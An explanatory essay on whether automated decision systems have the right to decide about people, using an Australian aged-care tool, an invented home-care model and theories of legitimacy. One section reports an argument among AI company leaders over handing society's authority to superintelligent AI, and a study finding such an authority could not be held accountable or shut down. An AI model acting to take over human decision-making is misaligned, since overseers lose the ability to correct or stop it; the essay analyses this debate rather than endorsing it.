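# Legitimacy and public trust as grounds for overseeing AI systems

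## What legitimacy, trust and robustness mean, and the example used throughout

Public agencies and private companies increasingly use software to decide, or help decide, who receives home care, who gets a loan, which applicants an employer interviews and which posts a reader sees. The people affected rarely chose the software and can seldom see how it works. Much of the effort to oversee such systems goes into testing how often they err, whether they stay reliable when conditions change and how well they resist attack. Some legal scholars and political philosophers argue that testing does not show whether those who run a system have any right to make these decisions. In practice, an overseer has to decide what else must be true of a system that has passed its tests before it may make decisions about people.

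Australian officials are having a similar dispute. The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing uses the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithms set an older person's funding level and, for support at home, a priority category. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors have no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judge clinically inappropriate, and the public information did not adequately explain how answers turn into results. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 completed assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions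 of the tool and earlier legislation.

EconoTimes noted that the Ombudsman did not test the tool's clinical accuracy. The Ombudsman also did not estimate how often the tool erred, so the finding holds whether or not the tool is accurate. A month later, a Senate committee made a similar demand, but at least partly because the tool works badly. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and called for legislation to let assessors override the algorithm.

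### Systems, oversight, robustness and trust

An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, using either fixed rules or machine learning, where the software derives its own rules from past data. The definition includes software that only shapes decisions because a score that a busy official nearly always accepts in practice determines the outcome for the person concerned, even if the official signs the letter. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses a similar definition, which includes partly automated decisions and covers private uses such as employee screening as well as public ones such as pre-trial detention.

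The deployer is the agency or company that uses a system to make decisions about people. It may have bought the system from a developer or vendor that never meets the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

Oversight means having both the power to inspect, correct, stop or forbid a system and the duty to answer for using that power. The Australian assessors can see a result they think is wrong but cannot change it, so by this definition they do not oversee the tool. A regulator that could switch the tool off but answered to nobody would not oversee it either, because the unaccountable power would only have moved to the regulator.

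Technical robustness covers a system's accuracy, reliability, security and safe behaviour, under testing and in use. Performance in use matters because vendors update models and legislatures amend the rules that models apply. A good trial of last year's version is evidence only about that version, which was the Ombudsman's objection to the department's 22,000 trials.

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, or on the institutions behind it, without checking for themselves. A system or institution is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whether or not people give it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that in 2021 Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux examined 83 empirical papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions and found that the papers often defined trust incompletely or not at all. A survey finding that people "trust"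 a system may therefore mean that they expect it to be accurate, that they would use it, or simply that they do not mind it.

Trust also differs from believing that someone has the right to decide. A driver relies on a navigation app without thinking that its maker has any authority over where she goes. A litigant may accept a court's right to rule on her case and still pay a lawyer to check every step.

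### Having the right to decide, and people believing in it

The word "legitimacy" has two meanings, and much of the confusion in debates about AI comes from failing to distinguish them. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. In the paper's example, people who argue over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization disagree about whether it has the right to rule, not about what anyone believes. More generally, normative legitimacy is having the right to hold and use a power over others. Perceived legitimacy, which some writers call descriptive or sociological, is the belief among those subject to a power that its holder holds it rightfully.

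The sociologist Max Weber made belief central to legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that a regime is legitimate when its participants have a certain faith in it, which he traced to long tradition, the charisma of rulers or trust in legality. Weber wanted to explain why some social orders last, and on this account faith in an order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. The definition works well for explaining obedience, but it causes problems when used to decide whether a power is rightful.

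The political theorist David Beetham disagrees with Weber about legitimacy, though writers on AI often cite them together as though they agreed. In *The Legitimation of Power*, Beetham (1991) calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Beetham argues that if legitimacy were only belief, then the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor, and nothing need have been wrong with how they ruled. For Beetham, a power relation is legitimate when one can justify it in terms of people's beliefs, which requires judging the power itself rather than counting its supporters. The judgement has three parts: whether the power conforms to established rules, whether beliefs shared by the powerful and the subordinate justify those rules, and whether the subordinate have shown consent by some recognised act, such as voting or entering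 a contract.

Beetham's example is the British electoral system, whose results increasingly diverged from the votes cast. In Beetham's view, the system's legitimacy weakened before the public acknowledged any problem and without any change in people's beliefs about representation. Surveying people on whether the system was legitimate would not have revealed the decline.

The two positions are easily confused. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), credits Beetham with the view that legitimacy is a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that others exercise it rightfully, which is Weber's view or close to it. The distinction matters because an overseer following Weber would ask the people affected what they think, while one following Beetham would use the public record to read the statute, compare the rules with standards the public already holds,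 and look for acts of consent. Beetham's approach still falls short of full normative legitimacy because it measures a power against its own society's standards without asking whether those standards are sound.

Several philosophers do treat legitimacy as a right, but they disagree about what that right consists of. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) describes a state's legitimacy as a complex moral right to impose binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to use coercion if they do not. Following John Locke, Simmons holds that only the subjects' free and informed consent can create this right. Their belief that the state is legitimate is not enough, because a state could then create its own legitimacy through indoctrination, and people have often come to feel obliged to rulers who held power only by force.

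Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, is less demanding in one respect, because a government can be legitimate even if nobody owes it obedience, as long as it is morally justified in wielding political power. But where a people could authorise its government democratically, Buchanan thinks that only a democratic government is legitimate. Buchanan also notes that the administrators of a prison or a mental hospital exercise power that the state has delegated to them. A benefits agency is in much the same position, so any right it has to make decisions must come from outside the agency.

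Applbaum argues in *Legitimacy* (2019) that correct procedure is not enough either: a properly elected government still lacks the right to rule if it fails to protect basic rights, to treat citizens as political equals or to act coherently. For Applbaum, the right to rule is a power to change people's legal situation, and it does not automatically give them a duty to obey. Lefkowitz's review of the book, also titled *Legitimacy*, quotes the idea that the subject of a legitimate authority "has no moral immunity against the loss of legal rights". Lefkowitz doubts that this explains how a conscientious citizen should weigh the law, since it seems to give her only a prudential reason to comply. But Applbaum's account fits automated decisions about benefits fairly well. An agency that lowers someone's care hours changes what she is entitled to without ordering her to do anything, and she wants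 to know whether it had the standing to make that change.

None of these three philosophers holds that an authority gains the right to rule just because people believe it has one. Such beliefs can also be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt name Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron as firms that passed for upstanding corporate citizens until their misconduct became public. In September 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and held pollution down while the test lasted. The public's confidence in the company had been real, but it was based on false information. The case is limited as evidence because a carmaker does not claim to rule its customers, but it does show that public approval can be a poor way to tell whether a company deserves its standing.

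Stone and Mittelstadt expect the instrument to be even less accurate for automated decision systems. People stop re-examining institutions that have become part of daily life, software makes decisions seem objective, and vendors often keep their systems proprietary, which leaves the public with little information to judge them by. These are plausible reasons to expect error, though they don't measure it. The error can also run in the other direction. Simmons points out that a state may have every right to rule and still be unpopular because its subjects are deceived or manipulated.

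Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. People who think a system has no right to make decisions about them will resist or avoid it, and the threat of losing public support can push a deployer to reform.

Legitimacy in the normative sense is also a less demanding standard than justice. An agency can have the right to decide and still decide some cases badly. Buchanan and Keohane warn against merging the two standards, partly because people disagree so much about what justice requires and partly because progress towards justice needs working institutions. They argue that a legitimate but flawed institution should be reformed.

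### Due process and equal protection

In the United States, two constitutional guarantees turn some of these concerns into law. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government, and the Fourteenth bars the states, from depriving any person of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". The duty of fair procedure that courts derive from these words is called procedural due process. The Fourteenth Amendment also forbids a state to deny any person within its jurisdiction "the equal protection of the laws", and the Supreme Court reads the Fifth as imposing a corresponding duty on the federal government.

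Both guarantees bind governments but, with narrow exceptions, not private firms, so a bank or an employer that uses the same software is governed by statutes and contracts instead. Other legal systems have similar protections. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides for good administration and equality before the law, and the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. British and Australian courts enforce procedural fairness as part of the common law.

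### An invented home-care system

The following example and its figures are invented. A US state agency pays for aides who help people at home with washing, dressing and meals. Nurses used to visit each person and set the weekly hours. The agency replaces the nurses' assessments with a model bought from a private vendor and applies it to all 10,000 people in the programme. The model cuts hours for 2,000 of them. Of these cuts, 300 are wrong, meaning that a careful assessment under the programme's own rules would not have made them. The other 1,700 are correct.

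The 10,000 people fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a trait that the law protects, such as race.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People receiving care | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| People whose hours the model cuts | 900 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Cuts as a share of the group | 15% | 27.5% | 20% |
| Wrong cuts | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Wrong cuts as a share of all cuts | 11.1% | 18.2% | 15% |
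| Wrong cuts as a share of the group | 1.7% | 5% | 3% |

The vendor can truthfully tell the agency that 97% of recipients suffered no wrong cut, and a lawyer for the recipients can truthfully say that about one cut in seven was wrong. Both figures are based on the same 300 people, but the vendor divides by all recipients and the lawyer divides by only those whose hours were cut. Which total matters depends on what one wants to know. Neither figure covers people who needed more hours but whose hours stayed the same, and the example leaves them aside.

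The terms defined above describe different facts about this programme. The error counts concern technical robustness. Trust shows in how recipients respond to the letter. A recipient who trusts the agency may accept a wrong cut and manage with too few hours, while a neighbour who trusts nobody may spend weeks contesting a correct one. If most recipients think the agency is entitled to use the model, the agency has perceived legitimacy. Whether it is in fact entitled to let a company's software take over the nurses' judgement is a separate question that can't be answered from the table, and arguably couldn't be even if the 300 were zero.

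Whoever oversees this programme must first establish the grounds for oversight, then trace who gained power over the recipients when the nurses lost theirs, and decide whether and how to authorise the model. Next, they must decide how much process each recipient should get, provide notice, reasons, review and repair, and test whether the model treats groups A and B unequally. After that, they must measure trust, check whether the programme deserves it, and supervise the model for as long as it is in use.

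## Why a system that works may still lack the right to decide

Suppose the home-care model never made a wrong cut. The agency could then show that it had lowered nobody's hours without good reason, and some philosophers would say that it needed no further justification. Others would say that a recipient could still fairly ask why this agency, using this company's software, was deciding her hours at all. Their position rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

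1. Whoever controls an automated decision system holds power over its decision subjects, because the controller can make decisions that affect their interests without their agreement.
2. Among free and equal people, anyone who holds power over others needs a justification for holding it.
3. Using a power well (accurately, fairly, efficiently and for good purposes) does not by itself justify holding it.
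4. Tests of a system show, at most, that its controllers use their power well.
5. Therefore tests alone cannot show that the controllers are entitled to their power.

Stone and Mittelstadt make essentially this argument. It concludes only that error figures can't establish whether the agency has the right to use the model. A deployer may already have that right, as when a company hires and fires under laws made by a legitimate government. Stone and Mittelstadt ask for a new justification only where a system creates a new power or transfers an existing one to someone else. Most of the disagreement is over the third premise.

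### Who may decide, how, and for what ends

Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold a power from how the holder must use it and for what ends. Their example of the first question is why Magistrate Smith, rather than Joe, is entitled to set someone's bail. Rules about how to decide include giving notice, being consistent and allowing challenges. Limits on ends exclude purposes that conflict with accepted moral and social norms. Joe might give notice, treat like cases alike and care only about justice and public safety, but he would still have no right to set bail because he is not the magistrate.

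Their other example is a skilled investor whose friend spends on impulse and favours risky investments. The investor would manage the friend's money better, follow sound procedures and act only in the friend's interests. None of this entitles the investor to take over the account. If the investor did so anyway, the friend would still have a grievance even if the portfolio grew, which Stone and Mittelstadt call a "residual moral complaint".

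The example persuades partly because the money already belongs to the friend. A home-care recipient has no prior right to set her own hours at public expense, so somebody else has to set them. Bail is a closer comparison, because defendants can't set their own bail either. Joe still seems to have no right to set it, but this intuition now depends on a recognised process having appointed a magistrate. If a flood had cut off the town and left it without a magistrate, Joe's good judgement would count for much more. The examples therefore show that competence doesn't entitle anyone to displace a person who already has the right to decide, but they are weaker evidence that competence counts for nothing when nobody has that right.

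Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on AI regularly treat how well someone decides as the answer to whether they have the right to decide. On their reading, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat limits on predictive accuracy as threats to legitimacy, Waldman rejects efficiency as a ground but keeps fairness, and Calo and Citron rely on efficiency and expertise. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness all describe how someone uses a power. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that expertise, though it sounds more like a qualification for office, matters because experts decide more competently and keep to the goals the public gave them. They also worry that if legitimacy consisted of these qualities, a deployer could gain rightful power over people simply by scoring well on them.

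Stone and Mittelstadt's criticism fits some of its targets less well than others. They acknowledge that Angelina Wang and colleagues, whom they also criticise, consider accuracy, efficiency and fairness necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. They also allow that a grant of power can come with restrictions, so that an official who decides unfairly acts outside the grant and has no right to make that decision. Poor performance can therefore remove the right to decide, even though good performance cannot create it, so an overseer who accepts the whole argument still has reason to keep testing the system.

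### Whether people will accept a system that works

Abiri also separates performance from legitimacy, but means perceived legitimacy. Abiri uses "alignment" for whether a system pursues the right objectives, reduces risk and behaves safely under evaluation, and "legitimacy" for what right someone has to set those objectives and whether the people living under the system accept that authority. Abiri argues that even a "perfectly benevolent AI" could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis.

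Abiri argues that "alignment gains without legitimacy invite political and social blowback", and draws on social media as evidence. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak, organise and find an audience, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for online speech. The firms then risked losing users and facing heavier regulation.

The case does not support that lesson very well, because the gains Abiri lists are in access, distribution and creativity, and none of these is alignment in Abiri's own sense. A recommendation system can bring a post to millions of people while pursuing a poor objective, such as keeping them on the site whether or not they benefit, and critics accused the platforms of this. Some people objected to what the systems did, citing harassment or misinformation, and others objected to private firms making the rules. Because both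 complaints arrived together, it is impossible to tell from the backlash how much anger would have remained if the platforms had worked as well as their users wished. The case does support the weaker claim that a useful and popular system can still lose public acceptance.

To separate complaints about performance from complaints about who makes the rules, a researcher would have to hold performance fixed and change the rule-maker. For example, users could be shown identical moderation decisions, attributed to a company in one case and to an elected body in another. Abiri has better support in the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept decisions more readily, even decisions that go against them, when authorities explain them in ways that signal neutrality and respect. Acceptance evidently depends on more than the outcome, but explanation is part of how an authority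 decides, and Tyler's finding doesn't show that people care who the authority is.

Abiri's claim that a benevolent system *could* face a crisis needs less evidence than this, because one plausible case would be enough. An overseer deciding where to spend effort would also want to know how likely such a crisis is, and social media provides little evidence about that. A crisis would not prove that the deployer lacked the right to decide, since public belief can be mistaken in either direction. The argument from acceptance still gives an overseer a practical reason to look beyond accuracy, because a home-care programme will work badly if recipients refuse assessments, even if its model is highly accurate.

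### Power given for the sake of expertise

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) starts with why US agencies have power at all. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, yet agencies write rules, enforce them and interpret them. The usual defence is that a few hundred legislators and their staff cannot master railways, disease control and nuclear energy, so Congress passes power to bodies that can build up expertise and adapt as conditions change. The Supreme Court has accepted this reasoning and requires little more of Congress than an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts have also deferred to agencies largely because of their expertise, although in 2024 the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

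Suppose an agency adopts software that its officials cannot explain, correct or adapt. The officials no longer bring expertise to individual cases, and they have no more discretion over them than a legislator would. The agency has kept its power but given up the qualities that were the reason for granting it. Calo and Citron conclude that such automation undermines the case for having the agency. They distinguish it from hiring a private contractor, who can still know the subject, give reasons and respond to changing needs. They recommend that agencies choose tools that strengthen their expertise, and do not want to ban the technology.

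Their leading case closely resembles the invented programme. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm, which reduced one amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". Officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. In court, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed the errors the recipients' side uncovered, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them. Michigan's unemployment agency spent nearly $45 million on MiDAS, a system that went live in October 2013 and accused more than 34,000 people of fraud within two years. The agency made no effort to check the findings, and when it eventually reviewed its fraud cases, it reversed 64% of them.

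Both systems worked badly, so they are awkward evidence for an argument about expertise, since anyone who judges systems purely by their results would have stopped them too. A better test would be a system that decides well although no official can explain it, and Calo and Citron don't supply one. Arkansas does suggest that the two failings are connected in practice, because officials who did not understand the software were badly placed to notice that it was failing. Calo and Citron acknowledge that litigation presumably brings the worst systems to light, though it may equally reveal only a small share of the bad ones. They also acknowledge that most of their examples come from states, while their constitutional argument concerns federal agencies, and that officials could, in principle, become experts in the systems they run, although they think two decades of experience give little reason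 to expect it.

Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise concerns how officials decide, so it can't explain why they are entitled to decide. They seem to miss part of Calo and Citron's argument, which is that the legislature gives an agency its power and does so because of the agency's expertise. If that expertise is a condition of the grant, an agency that abandons it exceeds its authority, a possibility that Stone and Mittelstadt themselves allow for. Whether it is a condition is harder to settle, because a legislature can have a motive for granting power without making the grant depend on it. The intelligible-principle test concerns what the statute tells the agency to do, not whether the agency still has the skills that Congress hoped for.

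### The case for judging by results

Other philosophers reject the third premise and hold that results can justify having power as well as using it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz starts from much the same worry as Stone and Mittelstadt about how anything could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. On his service conception of authority, an authority is legitimate when people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by following their own judgement. For example, a patient is more likely to get her dose right by following a competent pharmacist's recommendation than by choosing the dose herself. Deferring to the pharmacist need not insult her freedom, because she already had reasons to get the dose right.

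In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson judges governments by their results. He agrees, with qualifications, that a legitimate government today must be democratic, but only because democracy produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. Christopher Wellman argues that a state may coerce its citizens because nothing else can rescue them from the dangers of living without one, and because the burden on each of them is reasonable. Neither asks for a further argument for the right to rule once it has been shown that no better arrangement is available.

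Results-based theories can also explain why it is wrong to take over a friend's finances. Running your own life has value even when you do it imperfectly, so the takeover does the friend a harm that isn't financial, and a theory that considers every consequence can count that harm. But the home-care recipient was never going to set her own hours, so the model takes no such choice away from her. The relevant comparison is between the model and the nurses.

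Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, describes the choice as between digital algorithms and human ones. Critics of automation may find this comparison uncomfortable. Officials forget things, get tired, anchor on the first figure they see, and carry implicit biases about race and gender, and a group decision can be as hard to explain as a model's output. Comparing a model with an ideal official therefore understates what people lose when an agency keeps the officials it has.

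To measure that loss in the invented programme, suppose the nurses would have made 500 wrong cuts among the same 10,000 people, against the model's 300. An overseer who forbids the model because nobody properly authorised it leaves 200 more people without care that they need. Some of them may miss meals or fall while the legislature debates, and they could reasonably ask how they benefited from the overseer's principle.

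Existing law may not forbid such a system either. *Regulating by Robot* (2017), by Coglianese and David Lehr, argues that machine learning can satisfy the constitutional limits on delegation. A learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of its goal, and they take this to guarantee an intelligible principle. An algorithm also has no interests of its own, unlike the private parties an agency might otherwise give its power to. Coglianese's later report likewise finds no categorical bar in the law on delegation, due process, transparency, privacy or equal protection, though it stresses that much depends on how an agency uses a given system. Calo and Citron answer that an objective function bears no resemblance to a principle that directs officials, and that Coglianese and Lehr "conflate the test itself for the reasons behind it". A delegation could pass the test and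 still defeat the purpose of delegating. This is a good reply to anyone who treats legality as proof of legitimacy, but it doesn't show that courts would forbid the system.

A validated model is comparable to a thermometer where people agree on what it should measure. An inspector who fines a restaurant for keeping food too warm has to show that the thermometer reads accurately, but nobody expects the inspector to explain how it works. "Need for care" has no agreed scale like the one for temperature, so whoever builds the home-care model has to settle matters that the programme's rules leave open, such as how much a risk of falling should count against the strain on a daughter who helps at weekends. Validation can show that the model applies those choices consistently, but not who was entitled to make them.

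Philosophers have also criticised the results-based view directly. David Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that Daniel Viehoff reaches the same conclusion without doubting that experts know more. Raz avoids this fallacy because he holds that knowledge confers authority only if following the expert helps people act on their own reasons. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* objects more specifically that Raz's test fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. One difficulty is that the test compares an authority with each person's own judgement. A benefits agency might therefore have authority over a recipient who misjudges her needs but not over her neighbour, a retired nurse who judges hers well, which would make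 a public programme very hard to run.

Raz's view also requires more of the agency than a good test score. On Rost's reading of Raz, people must be able to judge an authority's performance for themselves, though they need not follow its reasoning. The home-care recipients cannot judge the agency's performance if it publishes nothing, or only the vendor's 97% figure without the share of cuts that were wrong.

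Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a good enough end can make it permissible to use a power that its holder has no right to. The government of apartheid South Africa, for example, was illegitimate, yet it could permissibly enforce the law against murder. By the same reasoning, an overseer might let the agency keep using the more accurate model for a limited time while it seeks proper authority, for the sake of the 200 people whom the nurses would have failed. The agency would still have to answer the complaint about who is deciding, although a strict results theorist would see no complaint left to answer.

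The two sides differ more sharply if the legislature considers the model and rejects it. Anyone who thinks the legislature has the right to decide must then accept the extra wrong cuts that result from respecting that right. A results theorist might override the legislature, but doesn't have to, because Arneson's test applies to a form of government over time, and democracy could pass it even though legislatures sometimes reject a useful tool.

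### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of this choice, involving AI far more intelligent than humans. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others thought it would be unreasonable, and perhaps morally wrong, for people to keep control once AI had proved better than they are at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, saying that people would have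 a reason to drive less if statistics showed the cars were safer.

Mills quoted Amodei saying in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

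Rival executives rejected any such transfer. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

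Amodei replied on the day the Axios report appeared, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro quotes him as writing that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-government. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too used the words "a terrible idea", about handing governance to AI. He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy for AI is "clearly desirable in many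 cases and will save a lot of lives", but he also thought that some deployments might have to slow down or stop. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

In their public statements, Amodei and Altman both reject the idea that better results would entitle AI to govern. Castro suggests that the executives may be closer in practice than their rhetoric implies. The line between completing a task and governing remains unsettled. The home-care model completes a task from start to finish, and in doing so it determines what a state gives to a disabled person. Amodei's distinction, as the press reported it, leaves unclear which side of the line such a system falls on.

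Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI would take over running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that the consensus exists because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. He published the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as a personal view and not OpenAI's. If Ball is right about the industry, many of its members are relying on a prediction, which does not give anyone the right to bring the outcome about.

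On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want AI companies to agree on thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The statement does not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without specifying how society would make that decision.

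Rost argues that the results-based view is weakest when an authority is far more intelligent than the people it governs, because they may be unable to judge its performance. Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority against six requirements, including accountability, legitimacy and the ability to correct or shut it down, and finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might repair two by limiting the authority's scope and making the arrangement more resilient. The other two, in Rost's view, call for new political theory. One is that citizens could not follow the authority's reasons. The other is that citizens would be unfree by the standard of the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if the holder is perfectly benevolent and never uses it.

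The point about track records may be too strong for some decisions. A person who can't follow a chess program's reasoning can still count its wins, and a public that doesn't understand a medical AI could still count deaths. Counting helps much less when people disagree about which outcomes matter, as they do over most questions of government. Pettit's objection applies even without superintelligence. If a vendor can change the home-care model's settings overnight and no one can stop it, the vendor has the same kind of uncontrolled capacity over 10,000 people.

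### What each ground would have an overseer check

An overseer of the home-care programme who is concerned with the right to decide would start with the law and the contract. They would check whether the statute allows the agency to set hours by this method or requires a nurse's assessment. They would also check who chose the weights and thresholds, and whether anyone with authority over the programme approved them. A separate question is what could supply authority that is missing: consent, reasons that everyone could accept, or a democratic decision. The 300 wrong cuts are relevant to these checks only if the agency's authority depends on keeping errors below some level.

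To find out whether people accept the system, the overseer has to ask the recipients and their families. Interviewers should ask separately whether the model is accurate and whether the agency is entitled to use it, since people can answer the two questions differently. Refused assessments and withdrawals from the programme would also be informative, particularly if they were more common in group B, which has the higher rate of cuts, than in group A. Widespread approval would mean less if recipients had never learned how many of the cuts were wrong.

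An overseer could apply Calo and Citron's argument by testing the agency's staff. It could pick some of the 2,000 cuts and ask officials to explain each one without calling the vendor. It could also ask whether they could have found the 300 wrong cuts themselves, and whether they could adjust the model next month if the legislature changed the rules. If only the vendor could do these things, the agency would fail the test, however few wrong cuts the model made.

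An overseer who judges by results would want to know how the nurses would have done with the same people, which the vendor's 97% does not show. The comparison should cover people who needed more hours and didn't get them, and it should weigh how much harm each mistake did. It should also include other feasible arrangements, such as nurses who see the model's recommendation and can depart from it. If that arrangement produced only 150 wrong cuts and no other harm, the model's advantage over unaided nurses would not be enough to justify using the model alone.

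The model could do well on most of these checks and still fail one. Suppose it outperforms every feasible alternative, officials understand it and recipients accept it, but the statute requires a nurse to assess each person. An overseer who looked only at results might let the agency continue, unless ignoring the statute would do more harm in the long run. An overseer who asked about the right to decide would send the agency back to the legislature and have to decide whether the cuts could stay in place in the meantime.

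## Finding who gains power over whom

Before sending the home-care agency back to the legislature, an overseer needs to know whose power the legislature would be approving. The agency signs the letters, but the vendor's staff decided much of what determines a recipient's hours before the agency saw the software. Stone and Mittelstadt require legitimacy from anyone whose choices about a system's design, deployment or use substantially affect the people subject to its decisions, so several parties may have to answer for one system.

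A power map records who the parties are and what each of them controls. It covers four choices found in nearly every automated decision system. The target is the outcome the system is designed to predict or achieve. The data are the facts it uses and the past cases it learned from. The threshold is the score at which the result changes, and exceptions are cases where someone may override the result. The map also records who can leave, who can object and who is harmed by errors.

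*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to map most of who gained power over whom through pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. Pymetrics designed the games, which measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. Each employer supplied at least 50 people who already did the job, and the model learned to distinguish their play from that of random people in pymetrics' database. The model therefore measured how closely applicants resembled current staff, which isn't the same as how well they would do the job. Employers influenced the model mainly by choosing those staff. Pymetrics recommended a cut-off halfway up the scale, although some employers preferred three or five grades of result. Employers also decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for demographic data, and refusing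 made it harder for pymetrics to detect unequal treatment.

Applicants controlled little beyond how they played, and if the model did not recommend them, employers typically rejected them without having a person consider them. An employer that rejects someone this way plays a smaller part in the decision than its rejection letter implies.

### The map for the home-care programme

Suppose the vendor in the invented programme trained its model to predict, from answers to a fixed questionnaire, the weekly hours that nurses had awarded in the past. Suppose also that the agency cuts a person's hours when the prediction is far enough below her current hours.

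| | When nurses set the hours | With the vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target? | The legislature, through the programme's rules, as each nurse read them | The vendor, which chose to predict past awards |
| Who chooses the data? | The nurse, from what she saw and heard in the home | The vendor, which wrote the questionnaire |
| Who sets the threshold? | The nurse, case by case | The agency, once for everybody |
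| Who grants exceptions? | The nurse or her supervisor | Only the vendor, by changing the software |
| Who can leave? | A recipient who can do without the aides | The same recipient; the agency only when its contract ends |
| Who can object? | The recipient, to the nurse in the room and then to the agency | The recipient, to an agency that cannot change the model |
| Who bears a wrong cut? | The recipient and her family | The recipient and her family |

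The agency and the vendor each gained part of the nurses' power. The agency can now move a single threshold for 10,000 people at once, while the vendor controls the target, the data and the exceptions. A recipient whose daughter has just moved away could once have told the nurse. She can still tell the agency, but if the questionnaire has no question about family help, the model cannot take it into account.

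The last row stays the same, which should worry the overseer. The vendor earns the same fee whether a cut is right or wrong, and the agency saves an aide's wages either way. The 300 people with wrong cuts, most of them in group B, are the ones harmed. The vendor and the agency therefore have the most control over the errors and the least financial reason to look for them. The nurses didn't suffer for their mistakes either, but they had to face the people affected, which may have made some of them more careful.

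The row about leaving can easily overstate how free people are to avoid a system. Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways in which a person can be unable to avoid one. There may be only one provider, as with a criminal court; every provider in the sector may use similar systems; or an alternative may exist but be impractical to reach, such as a distant school that doesn't use an algorithm for admissions. They add that people with little money or social standing have the fewest alternatives. The same system therefore has more power over a poor recipient, who has to accept the result or go without help, than over her neighbour with savings, who can ignore the agency's letter and hire a private aide.

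### Lazar's automatic authorities

Lazar (2024) explains in *Automatic Authorities* what kind of power such a map should record. In Lazar's example, Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he otherwise wouldn't. She can affect his interests directly, by breaking his arm. She can change his options, by threatening to have it broken unless he hands over his employer's secrets. Or she can change his beliefs and desires, perhaps by showing him evidence that leaking the secrets would benefit society. Automatic authorities are computing systems through which somebody exercises this power by substantially determining what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be.

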